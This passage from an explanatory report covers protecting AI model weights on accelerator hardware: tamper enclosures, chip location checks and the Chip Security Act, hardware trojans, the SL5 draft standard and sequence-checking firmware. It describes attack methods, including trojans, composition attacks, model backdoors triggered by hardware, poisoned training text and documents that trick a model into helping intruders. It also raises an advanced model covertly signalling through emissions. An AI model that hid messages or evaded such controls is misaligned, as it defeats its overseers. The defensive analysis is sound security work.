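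This method also needs too much computation and memory for a large model. For some layers, the Edge TPU has to calculate every version and discard all but one, so three versions take about three times the computation. They need three times the memory, which would be 4.2 TB for Kimi K3. The protection grows with the square of the number of versions, so the method makes sense for a small model in a camera.

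The circuits that use keys to check firmware and sign attestation reports are small and seldom busy, so masking them adds almost no overhead to a large chip. Caliptra already protects some of its signature hardware against side channels. The engines that decrypt data arriving from the host also handle keys, but they are harder to mask because they have to keep up with the full speed of the link.

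### Detecting faults and shielding emissions

Protecting matrix arithmetic against faults is far cheaper than masking it. If C is the product of two matrices A and B, then

(column sums of A) × B = column sums of C

A chip can check a matrix product by calculating both sides of the checking equation and comparing them. For n × n matrices, the product takes about n³ steps and the check about 3n², so with n = 4,096 the check adds less than 0.1% to the computation. The check has to allow for rounding, so very small errors can pass, but these do little harm.

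Sensors can detect disturbances to a chip. Lee and colleagues describe a chip in which a small circuit repeatedly encrypts and decrypts the same value. If the value comes back changed, something has disturbed the chip. The circuit added 5.9% to the chip's area and detected all 3 million clock glitches and all 100,000 electromagnetic glitches in the tests. It would not detect a laser aimed at another part of the chip.

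A metal shield stops attacks from a distance. Horvath and colleagues say it would solve the problem they found at one metre, and shielded racks and rooms apply the same idea on a larger scale. A shield does little against someone who can remove it and hold a probe to the chip. When the *BarraCUDA* team reported their attack, NVIDIA acknowledged it and advised users to prevent physical access.

### The sealed boxes that banks use

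Banks keep the keys that protect card payments and PINs in hardware security modules, and RAND modelled its device for storing weights on these modules. In the best modules, a mesh of very thin conducting tracks surrounds the whole circuit board, and hard resin fills the gaps. A battery-powered circuit monitors the mesh even when the module is unplugged. If someone drills through the mesh, a track breaks or touches its neighbour, and the circuit erases the master key. Other sensors react to unusual voltages and to cold, because memory keeps its contents longer when frozen.

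The US and Canadian governments certify such devices under a standard called FIPS 140-3. It has four levels, and their physical requirements are roughly these:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of entry from any direction with immediate erasure, and protection against faults and abnormal voltage or temperature |

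At Level 2, the owner can discover an intrusion only by inspecting the device afterwards. At Level 3 and above, the device can respond by itself. Thiergart and colleagues call for at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between a developer's sites. For accelerators, they call for tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, which means in the compute cores and the memory. Level 4 is the more relevant comparison when the attacker is a state with a laboratory.

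A payment module only has to erase a few dozen bytes, because it encrypts everything else with the master key. An accelerator with unencrypted HBM would have to overwrite all of its memory. On a pair of Rubin GPUs, at the full speed that NVIDIA gives, this would take at least:

576 GB / 38,500 GB per second = 0.015 seconds

To erase unencrypted HBM when it detects tampering, the chip would need power until the erasure finished, and cutting the power would be an intruder's obvious first move. If the HBM were encrypted, the chip would only have to erase one internal key to make the data unreadable. This is a reason to encrypt HBM even though its wires aren't exposed.

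### Why an accelerator is hard to enclose

A security module uses a few tens of watts at most, and the heat can escape through the resin and the mesh. Suppose a 0.5-millimetre layer of ordinary resin covers 50 square centimetres, about the area of a large chip package. Resin conducts about 0.3 watts per metre and degree, so the temperature difference across the layer is:

- 25 watts: 25 × 0.0005 / (0.3 × 0.005) = 8 °C
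- 1,000 watts: 1,000 × 0.0005 / (0.3 × 0.005) = 333 °C

An accelerator completely enclosed in a tamper-detecting mesh would overheat and destroy itself. Its cooling plate has to press directly against the package and connect to liquid pipes, which leaves a large area that the mesh can't cover. Designers could make the plate part of the enclosure and add sensors that detect when someone lifts it.

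Power is another difficulty. Modern chips run at a little under one volt, so a chip drawing a kilowatt needs more than 1,000 amperes. The converters that supply this current have to sit right beside the chip. Putting them outside the enclosure lets an attacker measure or glitch the power, while putting them inside adds heat and more parts that can fail. The chip's fast links to the CPU and other GPUs also have to pass through the enclosure wall, and a probe might enter through any opening.

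It may be easier to enclose a whole server, which has more room for sensors and fewer cables leading out for each chip. But then a technician can't replace a faulty part without triggering the erasure. False alarms would be a nuisance as well. If each enclosure had one every ten years, a company with 100,000 of them would have:

100,000 / 10 / 365 = 27 false alarms per day

Each one would stop a server, and during training it could interrupt many other servers working on the same job. A developer could accept this more easily in a small group of machines that holds its best model than in every data centre it uses.

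As a cheaper compromise, the manufacturer could give Level 4 protection only to a small key store and encrypt everything else with the keys held there. This would protect stored weights and the chip's identity well. The weights would still be exposed in the compute cores during use, but parallelism and heat already make attacks hardest there.

### When the owner is the attacker

An intruder in a data centre has to hurry, but the owner of a chip has unlimited time and can buy more chips to practise on. This matters when a government or manufacturer builds controls into exported chips to limit how the buyer uses them.

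*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, 2024) examines two controls on how chips can be used. With *offline licensing*, a chip works only for a limited time or amount of computing and then needs a new signed licence. With a *fixed set*, a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a particular group of other chips, so a buyer can't combine many small purchases into one large training cluster.

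*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious design called FlexHEG, which adds a second processor to each accelerator to monitor its work and enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Both processors sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The design would be public, and the parties could update the rules later. Two rival states could then check each other's compliance without seeing each other's models. The design depends on the enclosure, which is very hard to build for an accelerator that draws a kilowatt of power.

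All of these controls can fail to the attacks described above. A voltage glitch might make a chip skip the licence check, and a laboratory might extract the key that identifies it. But the owner's task differs from a model thief's in one way that favours the defender. A thief needs to succeed once, on one chip. An owner who wants to run a forbidden training job has to free thousands of chips. If tampering costs $2,000 per chip, then 10,000 chips cost:

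10,000 × $2,000 = $20 million

A state could pay that, but the work would take time and ruin some of the chips. Modest protection can therefore be worthwhile for enforcing usage limits even when it would be useless for protecting weights. This advantage disappears if the attacker finds a flaw that software can exploit on every chip, or a secret that all the chips share, as AMD's chips shared a microcode key.

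### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The control closest to adoption is *location verification*, which is meant to catch smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most popular method. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers with a signed proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the time between challenge and answer sets an upper limit on the distance. For instance, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most this far away:

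0.005 seconds × 300,000 km per second / 2 = 750 km

The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is, but never nearer. The method works only if the chip's key is protected, because a smuggler who extracts the key can leave it in a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer the challenges.

According to Transformer, developers have demonstrated the technique on H100s, and a single smuggled shipment can contain 10,000 GPUs. Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to deal with such shipments, and members of both parties proposed a matching bill in the House.

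The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, but accounts of its contents differ. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026) reported that the bill didn't require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and accepted existing business practices as security mechanisms. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cited a press release from the House committee on China, which said the bill required location verification.

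By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who said that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the final version. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

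According to Eastland, the act would have the Commerce Department require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A company might satisfy the inventory monitoring option with records and inspections, without changing the chip. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspect chips have reached prohibited users.

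On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are. An industry group that NVIDIA belongs to had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Software is quicker to introduce than a new chip feature. The tracking software should work against a careless reseller, but an owner who controls the machine has more ways to falsify the location it reports.

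### Whether such controls add a new way in

On 31 July 2025, soon after the US allowed NVIDIA to resume sales of its H20 chip to China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the chip. A *backdoor* is a hidden way to get into a system or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

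A few days later, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that nobody should build backdoors or kill switches into chips. He wrote that a built-in off switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile states, and compared it with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found security flaws. He did not object to optional software that lets owners find or erase their own devices. NVIDIA's 2026 tracking requirement is less clearly optional, at least for the cloud companies it covers.

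Supporters of location checks can answer that the checks require almost nothing new. The chip already has an identity key and signs challenges for attestation. A location check measures how long the chip takes to respond and gives nobody a way to read its memory or send it commands. A government could order NVIDIA to sign malicious firmware whether or not the chip has a location feature.

This answer to Reber's objection is convincing for location checks but not for remote shut-off or licensing. A chip that stops without a new licence depends on whoever issues the licences. A state that stole the signing key could license its own smuggled chips, and a state that disabled the licensing service could eventually halt every chip that relied on it, including those of American allies. The risk is mostly to availability, though, because a licence check does not need access to the weights. The extra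 firmware could still contain ordinary bugs that give an attacker wider access.

Public designs would help with the suspicion as well as the bugs, because buyers could see what the control can do. FlexHEG proposes an open design for this reason. But buyers would still have to confirm that the chip matches the published design, and an enclosure that prevents tampering would also keep them from looking inside. They could open and examine a few chips from each delivery, then throw them away. That would catch a backdoor present in every chip, but could easily miss one that the manufacturer had put into only a few.

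## Tampering during design, manufacture and delivery

Many companies besides an accelerator's designer could put a hidden circuit into it. NVIDIA, for example, designs its accelerators but doesn't manufacture them. A *foundry*, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces the silicon, and memory makers, packaging plants, board assemblers and couriers all handle the product before a technician installs it. Someone who interferes at one of these stages may get past every protection described so far, because those protections are circuits too. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all the chip's security mechanisms.

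### From design files to the server rack

Chip designers write very little of a modern chip from scratch. They license finished blocks, such as memory controllers, and use design software to turn their description of the chip into a layout of *standard cells*, small ready-made circuits from the foundry's library that each perform a simple logic operation such as AND or NOT. The table lists what an attacker could do at each stage.

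| Stage | Who could interfere | What they could insert or swap | What it could defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed design blocks | An engineer at the block's supplier | A hidden circuit inside the block | Memory isolation or encryption |
| Design software | Its vendor, or an intruder who alters it | A circuit that the designers never asked for | Any protection on the chip |
| Foundry | An employee, or someone who intercepts the layout files | Added or swapped cells | Firmware and privilege checks |
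| Memory supplier | The maker of the HBM | Logic that copies or changes stored data | Secrecy of unencrypted weights, page tables |
| Packaging | The packaging plant | An extra chip inside the package | Secrecy of data on the HBM's wires |
| Board assembly | The contract manufacturer | An extra component, or a changed management controller | The host's firmware and software |
| Shipping and installation | A courier, a customs office, a spy agency, a technician | An interposer or a substitute part | The CPU's TEE |

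A state that wants one developer's weights has good reason to wait until delivery to tamper with the hardware. A courier can reach only one shipment, but the address on it shows where it is going. An engineer at a company that licenses memory controllers could tamper with every product that contains the company's controller, but may not know who will buy those products. Tampering during delivery also doesn't require a detailed understanding of the accelerator's design.

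If the HBM is unencrypted, the memory supplier is in a strong position to tamper with its contents. A Rowhammer attacker has to search for page-table bits that happen to flip, while a circuit hidden in the memory could change exactly the bits the attacker chose. It could probably also change the error-correction bits to match, so ECC wouldn't detect the change.

Attestation can detect some of these attacks. If someone replaces a whole accelerator with a fake, the fake fails the check because it has no valid identity key. But the chip measures its firmware, not its circuits, so a genuine accelerator with an extra circuit passes, as does one on a board with an extra component.

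### How a hardware trojan stays hidden

A hardware trojan usually has two parts, a *trigger* that detects a rare event and a *payload* that does the harm. The event might be a particular number on an internal wire or a counter reaching a certain value. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues) lists a kill switch and information leakage as typical payloads.

A payload that steals whole models would need a way to send terabytes out of the building, but encryption keys are easier to compromise. Suppose a trojan leaves only 32 truly random bits in a chip's random number generator. Every 256-bit key made from its output then has one of 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. Someone who had recorded the encrypted traffic could try them all on an ordinary computer, and the encryption would otherwise work normally.

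Factory tests are unlikely to set off a rare trigger. Suppose the trojan waits for one particular 64-bit number, and a tester feeds the chip a billion random numbers per second for a whole day. The chance of hitting the right one is:

10⁹ × 86,400 / 2⁶⁴ = 0.0000047, or about 1 in 210,000

A tester trying random numbers would need 585 years on average, and would also have to notice the effect. Manufacturers also run tests that exercise nearly every gate in the design. But they generate those tests from the design files, so the tests don't target gates that someone added later.

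A 64-bit trigger might still go off by accident. If 100,000 accelerators each process a billion random 64-bit numbers per second, the trigger value will turn up on one of them about every 51 hours. Real data isn't random, so this is only a rough guide, but an attacker who wanted to stay hidden for years would choose a longer trigger, such as one of 128 bits, which would practically never go off by accident.

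### Trojans that researchers have built

Researchers have put working trojans into manufactured chips. In 2016 a University of Michigan team presented A2, a tiny analogue circuit in a processor they had manufactured. It collects a little charge each time a certain wire switches. When a program makes the wire switch often enough, the circuit gives that program full privileges. In 2023 Perez and Pagliarini demonstrated in silicon that trojans can be added to a finished layout, the form in which a foundry receives a design.

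*FINN-Tro* (2026) describes an attack specific to AI hardware. It alters FINN, a software tool that turns a neural network into an accelerator design, so that the tool adds a trojan to the network's last layer. A counter triggers the trojan, which adds to the network's scores, subtracts from them, or swaps two of them, depending on the version. The researchers tested it on a PYNQ-Z1, a small board whose chip can be reconfigured after manufacture. Accuracy fell as intended, speed stayed nearly the same, and no check in the design process found the trojan. A developer who verified the model's weights would not have found it either, because the attack left the model and its weights unchanged.

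*HAMLOCK* (2025) describes an attack split between the model and the chip. The attacker adjusts a few neurons so that they respond unusually strongly to a chosen trigger, such as a red square in a picture. On a tampered accelerator, one trojan detects the strong response and another forces a wrong answer. A developer who tests the model on clean hardware would see it behave correctly, because the altered neurons do no harm by themselves.

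These experiments show that trojans work, but there is no publicly known, confirmed case of a state putting one into a commercial accelerator. That is only mildly reassuring, because a good trojan is designed to stay unnoticed. RAND lists compromised GPU hardware among the ways to attack an AI company's supply chain, but the three real incidents it gives for that kind of attack all involved software. RAND's experts also disagreed widely about how feasible supply-chain attacks are.

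### Interceptions and disputed reports

The evidence of tampering during delivery is much better. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a US National Security Agency (NSA) document, leaked by Edward Snowden, in which the agency described intercepting shipments of network equipment on the way to targets, installing surveillance implants, repacking the boxes and sending them on. A photograph showed staff opening a Cisco carton. RAND also cites a 2013 press report that US agencies planned to place millions of implants, a figure that covers both physical devices and software.

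The NSA targeted routers and servers, but its method would transfer easily to AI accelerators. A state has plenty of opportunities to tamper with a server that weighs over a hundred kilograms and crosses several borders, and installing an interposer such as DDRop takes minutes.

The best-known claim of tampering during manufacture is poorly supported. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg stood by its report and published a longer one in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an affected board. The attack is technically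 possible, but the report shouldn't count as a documented case.

### Comparing a chip with its design

The most direct way to find a trojan is to photograph the finished chip and compare it with the layout. Puschner and colleagues tested this on four chips, made with processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres (nm). One team made ten changes to each chip's design files, adding four cells and replacing six. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the team changed the files because it couldn't alter chips that already existed. The comparison is the same either way. The other team, which didn't know where the changes were, ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope.

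*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) later analysed the same images with a better method. The table gives both sets of results, with the number of false alarms in brackets.

| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | Replaced cells found, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 (0) | 6 of 6 (136) | 6 of 6 (30) |
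| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 (0) | 6 of 6 (6) | 6 of 6 (over 5,000) |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 (4) | 6 of 6 (11) | 6 of 6 (16) |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 (17) | 3 of 6 (343) | 6 of 6 (91) |

The first study found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, a rate of 0.015%. Some of the false alarms came from dirt, because a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. The 2026 method found every replaced cell, but bright spots in the 65 nm images badly degraded its results.

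These are good results against a careless attacker. The first study replaced cells at random, whereas a skilled attacker would choose a replacement that looks the same. Dorschel and colleagues compared the cells by their *vias*, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. In the 28 nm library, they found five pairs of cells that have different functions but identical dots. Most paired a cell with its opposite, such as one that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. A sharper microscope wouldn't distinguish these pairs by their vias. Methods that make the silicon's chemical treatment visible might distinguish them, but they are too expensive to use on a whole chip.

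To test what an attacker could do with these pairs, the researchers laid out a small open-source processor called Ibex. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version was enough to make the processor treat every program as fully privileged. One person with access to the layout files could make this change, and the foundry would not have to do anything differently. The researchers never manufactured this design. Without a trigger, the change would become obvious as soon as a program did something it should not be able to do. Adding a trigger would take many more swaps and give inspectors more to find.

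Designers can defend against this by setting their design software not to use the nine cell types in the five pairs. An attacker can still insert one of those cells, but the design no longer contains any cell it could be mistaken for. In the 28 nm test, excluding these cells made the chip 0.013% larger and raised its power use by 0.022%, so a company that designs accelerators has little reason not to do it.

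### From small test chips to an accelerator

The 28 nm test covered 0.96 square millimetres and took about 36 hours of microscope time. A large accelerator's main chip covers about 800, or 832 times as much. At the same rates, inspecting one would take:

- Microscope time: 832 × 36 hours = 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years
- False alarms: 832 × 360 = 300,000

A chipmaker with 40 microscopes could take the pictures in about a month, and the 2026 method would reduce the false alarms. But leading accelerators use processes of around 3 to 5 nm, so they pack more cells into each square millimetre and need higher-resolution images. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as cells shrink, though they base this on a single 28 nm library.

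The inspection also destroys the chip. One specimen is enough to check for a trojan that the foundry put into the *masks*, the stencils for printing the circuits, because every chip made from those masks has it. Tampering after manufacture may affect only a few chips, so a buyer would have to destroy many to have a good chance of finding it. If someone swaps 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a buyer who destroys 20 has about a 2% chance of finding a swapped one, and would have to destroy about 670 to have an even chance.

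Most buyers can't compare a chip with its layout because they don't have the layout. Open designs such as Caliptra help only partly, because they don't include the physical layout. The comparison also misses anything added before the layout was finished. A trojan in a licensed block, for example, is in both the layout and the chip, so the two match.

People at different stages may also work together. For example, an employee of the designer could alter the reference file to match changes made by an accomplice at the foundry. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a way to score the severity of such combinations, so that companies can decide which to guard against first.

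### Inventories, X-rays and electrical tests

Less destructive checks are useful mainly for boards and deliveries. Much of the supply-chain section in the standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies SP 800-161, NIST's guidance on managing supply-chain risk. A developer keeps an inventory of parts ranked by importance, assesses every supplier continuously, and writes its security requirements into contracts so that they also bind subcontractors. It also looks into its suppliers' suppliers and the companies that supply those. These measures make tampering harder to arrange and easier to investigate, but they can't show that a particular chip is free of it.

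The chip industry can't yet trace its products reliably. At a NIST workshop in April 2025, companies including AMD, Intel and Qualcomm made traceability their main goal for both the following year and 2028–2029, according to NIST (2026). Until they achieve it, a developer's inventory will have gaps in the early stages.

Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to use X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests to inspect critical hardware before first use and regularly afterwards. An ordinary X-ray machine can reveal an extra component on a circuit board. Researchers have needed a particle accelerator as the X-ray source to see individual circuits inside a chip without destroying it. Infrared imaging is easier but less detailed.

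Electrical tests compare a chip's power use or timing with those of a chip known to be clean. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) says that these tests can typically find a trojan only if it is at least a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of the size of the whole design. In a chip with about 80 billion transistors, such as the H100, that means at least 8 million transistors, whereas the Ibex trojan changed only two cells. A designer can build detection circuits into the chip instead, but the foundry can tamper with those too.

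Finally, developers would test a sample of accelerators on delivery to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests are worth doing because they find faulty or badly configured products. A chip with a dormant trojan would still pass, since it behaves correctly until the trigger arrives.

### Trusted foundries and the few leading suppliers

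If nobody can inspect a chip well enough, a developer can try to choose a manufacturer it trusts. RAND's SL5 benchmark limits hardware to what a company develops itself or buys from "an extremely reliable source". The US Defense Department has long accredited *trusted foundries* for military chips. But GlobalFoundries, a leading company in that programme, stopped developing processes smaller than 12 nm in 2018, so it can't make a competitive accelerator. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make leading-edge chips for government use under tighter security. That could eventually help AI companies, though they need far more chips than the military does.

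Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, which removes one outside company from the supply chain, but they still depend on a foundry. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the leading accelerators of NVIDIA, AMD and Google. A state that placed one capable agent at TSMC might therefore reach several AI developers at once, even if they had chosen different brands. Moving production to a plant in the developer's own country makes it harder for a foreign government to give orders to the management, but it offers less protection against a bribed employee with access to the layout files.

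### What a second supplier adds

Thiergart and colleagues ask developers to use several suppliers where feasible, and to compensate with other measures where the market doesn't allow it. Whether a second supplier improves security depends on how the developer arranges the parts.

For links between sites, the standard requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one behind the other. An attacker has to defeat both to read the data. If each has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, and the chances are independent, the risk is:

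0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Now suppose the developer runs the same model on two brands of accelerator, also with a 5% chance each. The attacker needs only one of them, because either holds a full copy of the weights:

1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, or nearly 10%

The second brand almost doubles the risk of theft. It also gives the developer's security team another design, set of firmware and attestation system to examine. But the developer can keep working if one supplier fails or turns out to be compromised, and can look for sabotage by running the same calculation on both brands. This comparison should reveal *HAMLOCK*'s forced wrong answers if the developer happens to check a request that contains the trigger.

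Even untampered chips can give slightly different results, because they round and add numbers in different ways. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) found that an attacker can use these small differences to build a model that misbehaves on one type of hardware and works normally on another, with no trojan in either chip. A developer that uses two brands therefore has to repeat its safety tests on both. A developer mainly worried about theft would do better to keep its most valuable weights on one kind of accelerator and use second suppliers for parts that work in series, such as the encryption devices.

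## Limiting which code runs and how much data can leave

Since nobody can fully inspect an accelerator, a developer has to plan for the chance that some of its chips, programs or employees have been compromised by an attacker. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues therefore calls for both better chips and barriers around them that should still hold if a chip fails. Most importantly, only approved code may run near the weights, and a hardware limit keeps large amounts of data from leaving.

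### An overlay on NIST's catalogue

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that started in March 2025. A small core team leads a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Security executives advise them. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but the draft says that the people named don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

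The draft is an *overlay* on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay leaves the catalogue's text unchanged and adds instructions for a particular use, so organisations that already follow the catalogue can see what they would have to add. For example, one NIST control requires organisations to prevent the exfiltration, or unauthorised removal, of information. For SL5, the overlay adds that a physical device must limit the data leaving any system that holds the weights.

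Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's baseline for cloud systems that hold secret information. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), a plan for the institute's AI overlays, assumes only NIST's moderate baseline. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from the same catalogue to stop organised criminals and insiders, and is meant to take a company six to 12 months to implement. SL5 takes longer mainly because it needs new buildings and chips.

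### Weight enclaves and signed code

An SL5 network has no connection to the internet. It can include several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, but every site must follow the same rules. The network contains smaller isolated networks called *weight enclaves*, which hold the machines that need direct access to the weights. These machines train, fine-tune and run the model, and support research into how it works internally.

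Inside an enclave, software can run only if the developer has tested and signed it, so researchers can't type in commands and try things out. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to check the signatures on its firmware and on *operator binaries*, the small programs that each carry out one step of a model's calculation, such as a matrix multiplication.

This rule would block the starting point of the Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, which all began with permission to run an ordinary program. But a signature only proves that somebody approved the code. Reviewers can miss flaws or knowingly approve malicious programs, so the draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on the weights.

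Most experiments can run outside the enclaves, elsewhere on the SL5 network. The draft's main example is a model that does AI research. The model runs in the enclave and writes code for an experiment. That untested code runs on separate machines with few privileges, so a bug or a hostile instruction in it can't reach the weights directly.

Attackers can also use incoming data. They could plant text in a training set that gives the model a hidden flaw, or write a document that tricks the model into helping an intruder. Under the draft, all outside data stays in a separate staging area until automatic screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's screening can't stop a sophisticated attacker. Code signing is the stronger protection because a machine can reliably check a signature but can't yet reliably judge the intent of a text.

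### Shielded rooms and racks

A limit on the enclave's cable is useless if data can leave another way, so the draft also sets rules for the building, based on ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms for handling highly sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier that blocks sound and radio signals, and the rules forbid windows unless safety codes require them. The power supply must have its own filtering to block power side channels.

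Visitors enter through a *mantrap*, a small space between two doors that never open at the same time. At least two people with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels must always be present, and they escort everyone else. Where secrets are stored in the open, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes. That may be too slow to stop an intruder from installing an interposer, which takes about three minutes, so having a second person in the room is probably the more useful protection.

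Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the shielded area run through hardened, alarmed pipes, even if the traffic is encrypted. Government rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

The racks in an enclave need shielding of their own, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz:

10^(100/10) = 10¹⁰

Only one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets through the shielding. This is a strong defence against an antenna outside the rack, such as the one that picked up a graphics card's emissions from a metre away. Thiergart and colleagues also consider the less familiar danger that an advanced model might deliberately vary its computer's emissions to send messages to a receiver outside.

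It is not yet settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, or whether an enclave should have its own rack, room or building. The answers will affect costs considerably, because a developer would have to shield thousands of racks that also need cooling pipes and cables.

### Permitted operations that leak in combination

Even if every signed program is harmless by itself, an attacker who takes over the host may be able to arrange approved operations so that together they leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a *composition attack*. The attacker could do this because the host normally tells the accelerator which operations to run, in what order and on what data.

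A simplified example shows the principle. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input by this table of weights:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Output 2 | 7 | 2 |

If the input is (1, 0), the output is (3, 7), which is the first column of weights. In normal use, that output goes into the next layer and only the final answer leaves the chip. But "multiply" and "return a result" are both approved operations, so a host that can run one directly after the other could extract the weights without unapproved code.

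The attack requires a compromised host and an accelerator that checks operations one at a time. If the chip encrypts its results for a particular user, the attacker must also have that user's key or be a user, and a state could become one by opening an account.

### Checking the whole sequence

One defence is for the accelerator's firmware to approve the complete sequence of operations before it decrypts anything. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a design for Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. The team worked at Huawei's research centre in Zurich and at ETH Zurich.

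Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, in *GUARDAIN*, describe a fuller version with tests of training as well as inference. It trusts only the accelerator and needs no TEE on the CPU. A request works as follows:

1. The developer and the user each agree on a secret key with the chip through a Diffie-Hellman exchange.
2. The host copies the encrypted weights, operator binaries and question into the chip's memory, and writes a list of tasks.
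3. When the host gives the command to start, the chip cuts off the host's access to that memory and to the task list.
4. The chip checks the tasks and their order, and stops if anything differs from the approved version.
5. It decrypts the weights and the question and runs the model.
6. It encrypts the answer with the user's key, erases the question, and lets the host collect the encrypted answer.

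The order of steps 3 to 5 is essential. If the chip decrypted the weights first, the host could copy them before losing access. If it checked the tasks while the host could still edit them, the host could swap one after the check.

For step 4, the developer calculates a tag for each operator binary with its secret key, then a tag for the whole series. With three operations:

sequence tag = MAC(developer's key, tag₁ ∥ tag₂ ∥ tag₃)

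MAC is a function that only someone with the key can calculate, and ∥ means joining the tags end to end. A different program or a different order gives a different sequence tag. The user receives this tag from the developer and sends the chip a protected version of it, along with a protected tag for the list of memory addresses where the programs start. The chip recalculates both tags. The list of addresses changes if the host adds, removes or reorders a task, and the sequence tag changes if the host puts another program at an approved address.

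The design also removes one reason to require a trusted CPU, because no program on the CPU has to read the user's question. Dhar and colleagues assume that the user's browser turns the question into tokens and encrypts them.

### How well the Huawei prototype worked

The researchers added about 2,000 lines of code to the chip's firmware and other software, and did not change the hardware. They tested the modified system on GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and a version of Llama for writing code.

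| Test | Extra time |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, input of 50 tokens | 16% |
| GPT-Neo, input of 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| Llama models, all input lengths | Generally under 0.1% |
| Loading GPT-Neo | 50–71%, or about 0.17 seconds |
| Training NanoGPT, 162 million parameters | 0.16% |

The added computation for each request is small and grows slowly with the length of the input, while the model's computation grows faster. The percentage overhead is therefore highest for a tiny model with a short question. Loading the model slows down by a much larger percentage, but a server loads it once and then answers many requests.

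These results are encouraging, but they come from a much simpler setting than a commercial service. The inference tests handled one request at a time on a single chip, whereas commercial services normally process many users' requests together. Dhar and colleagues don't allow several users to share a model on the same chip, because a malicious developer could work with one user to copy another's data. This restriction matters less for a company using the model internally, which could perhaps treat its whole staff as one user.

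The limit to one chip is more serious. Kimi K3's 1.4 TB of weights would fill at least 44 Ascend 910As, which would have to exchange encrypted data constantly. The chips' links carry 480 gigabits, or 60 GB, per second. The prototype encrypts on ordinary processor cores inside the accelerator, at 6.1 GB per second under the best conditions and around 1.6 for larger pieces of data:

- Best case: 60 / 6.1 = about 10 times too slow
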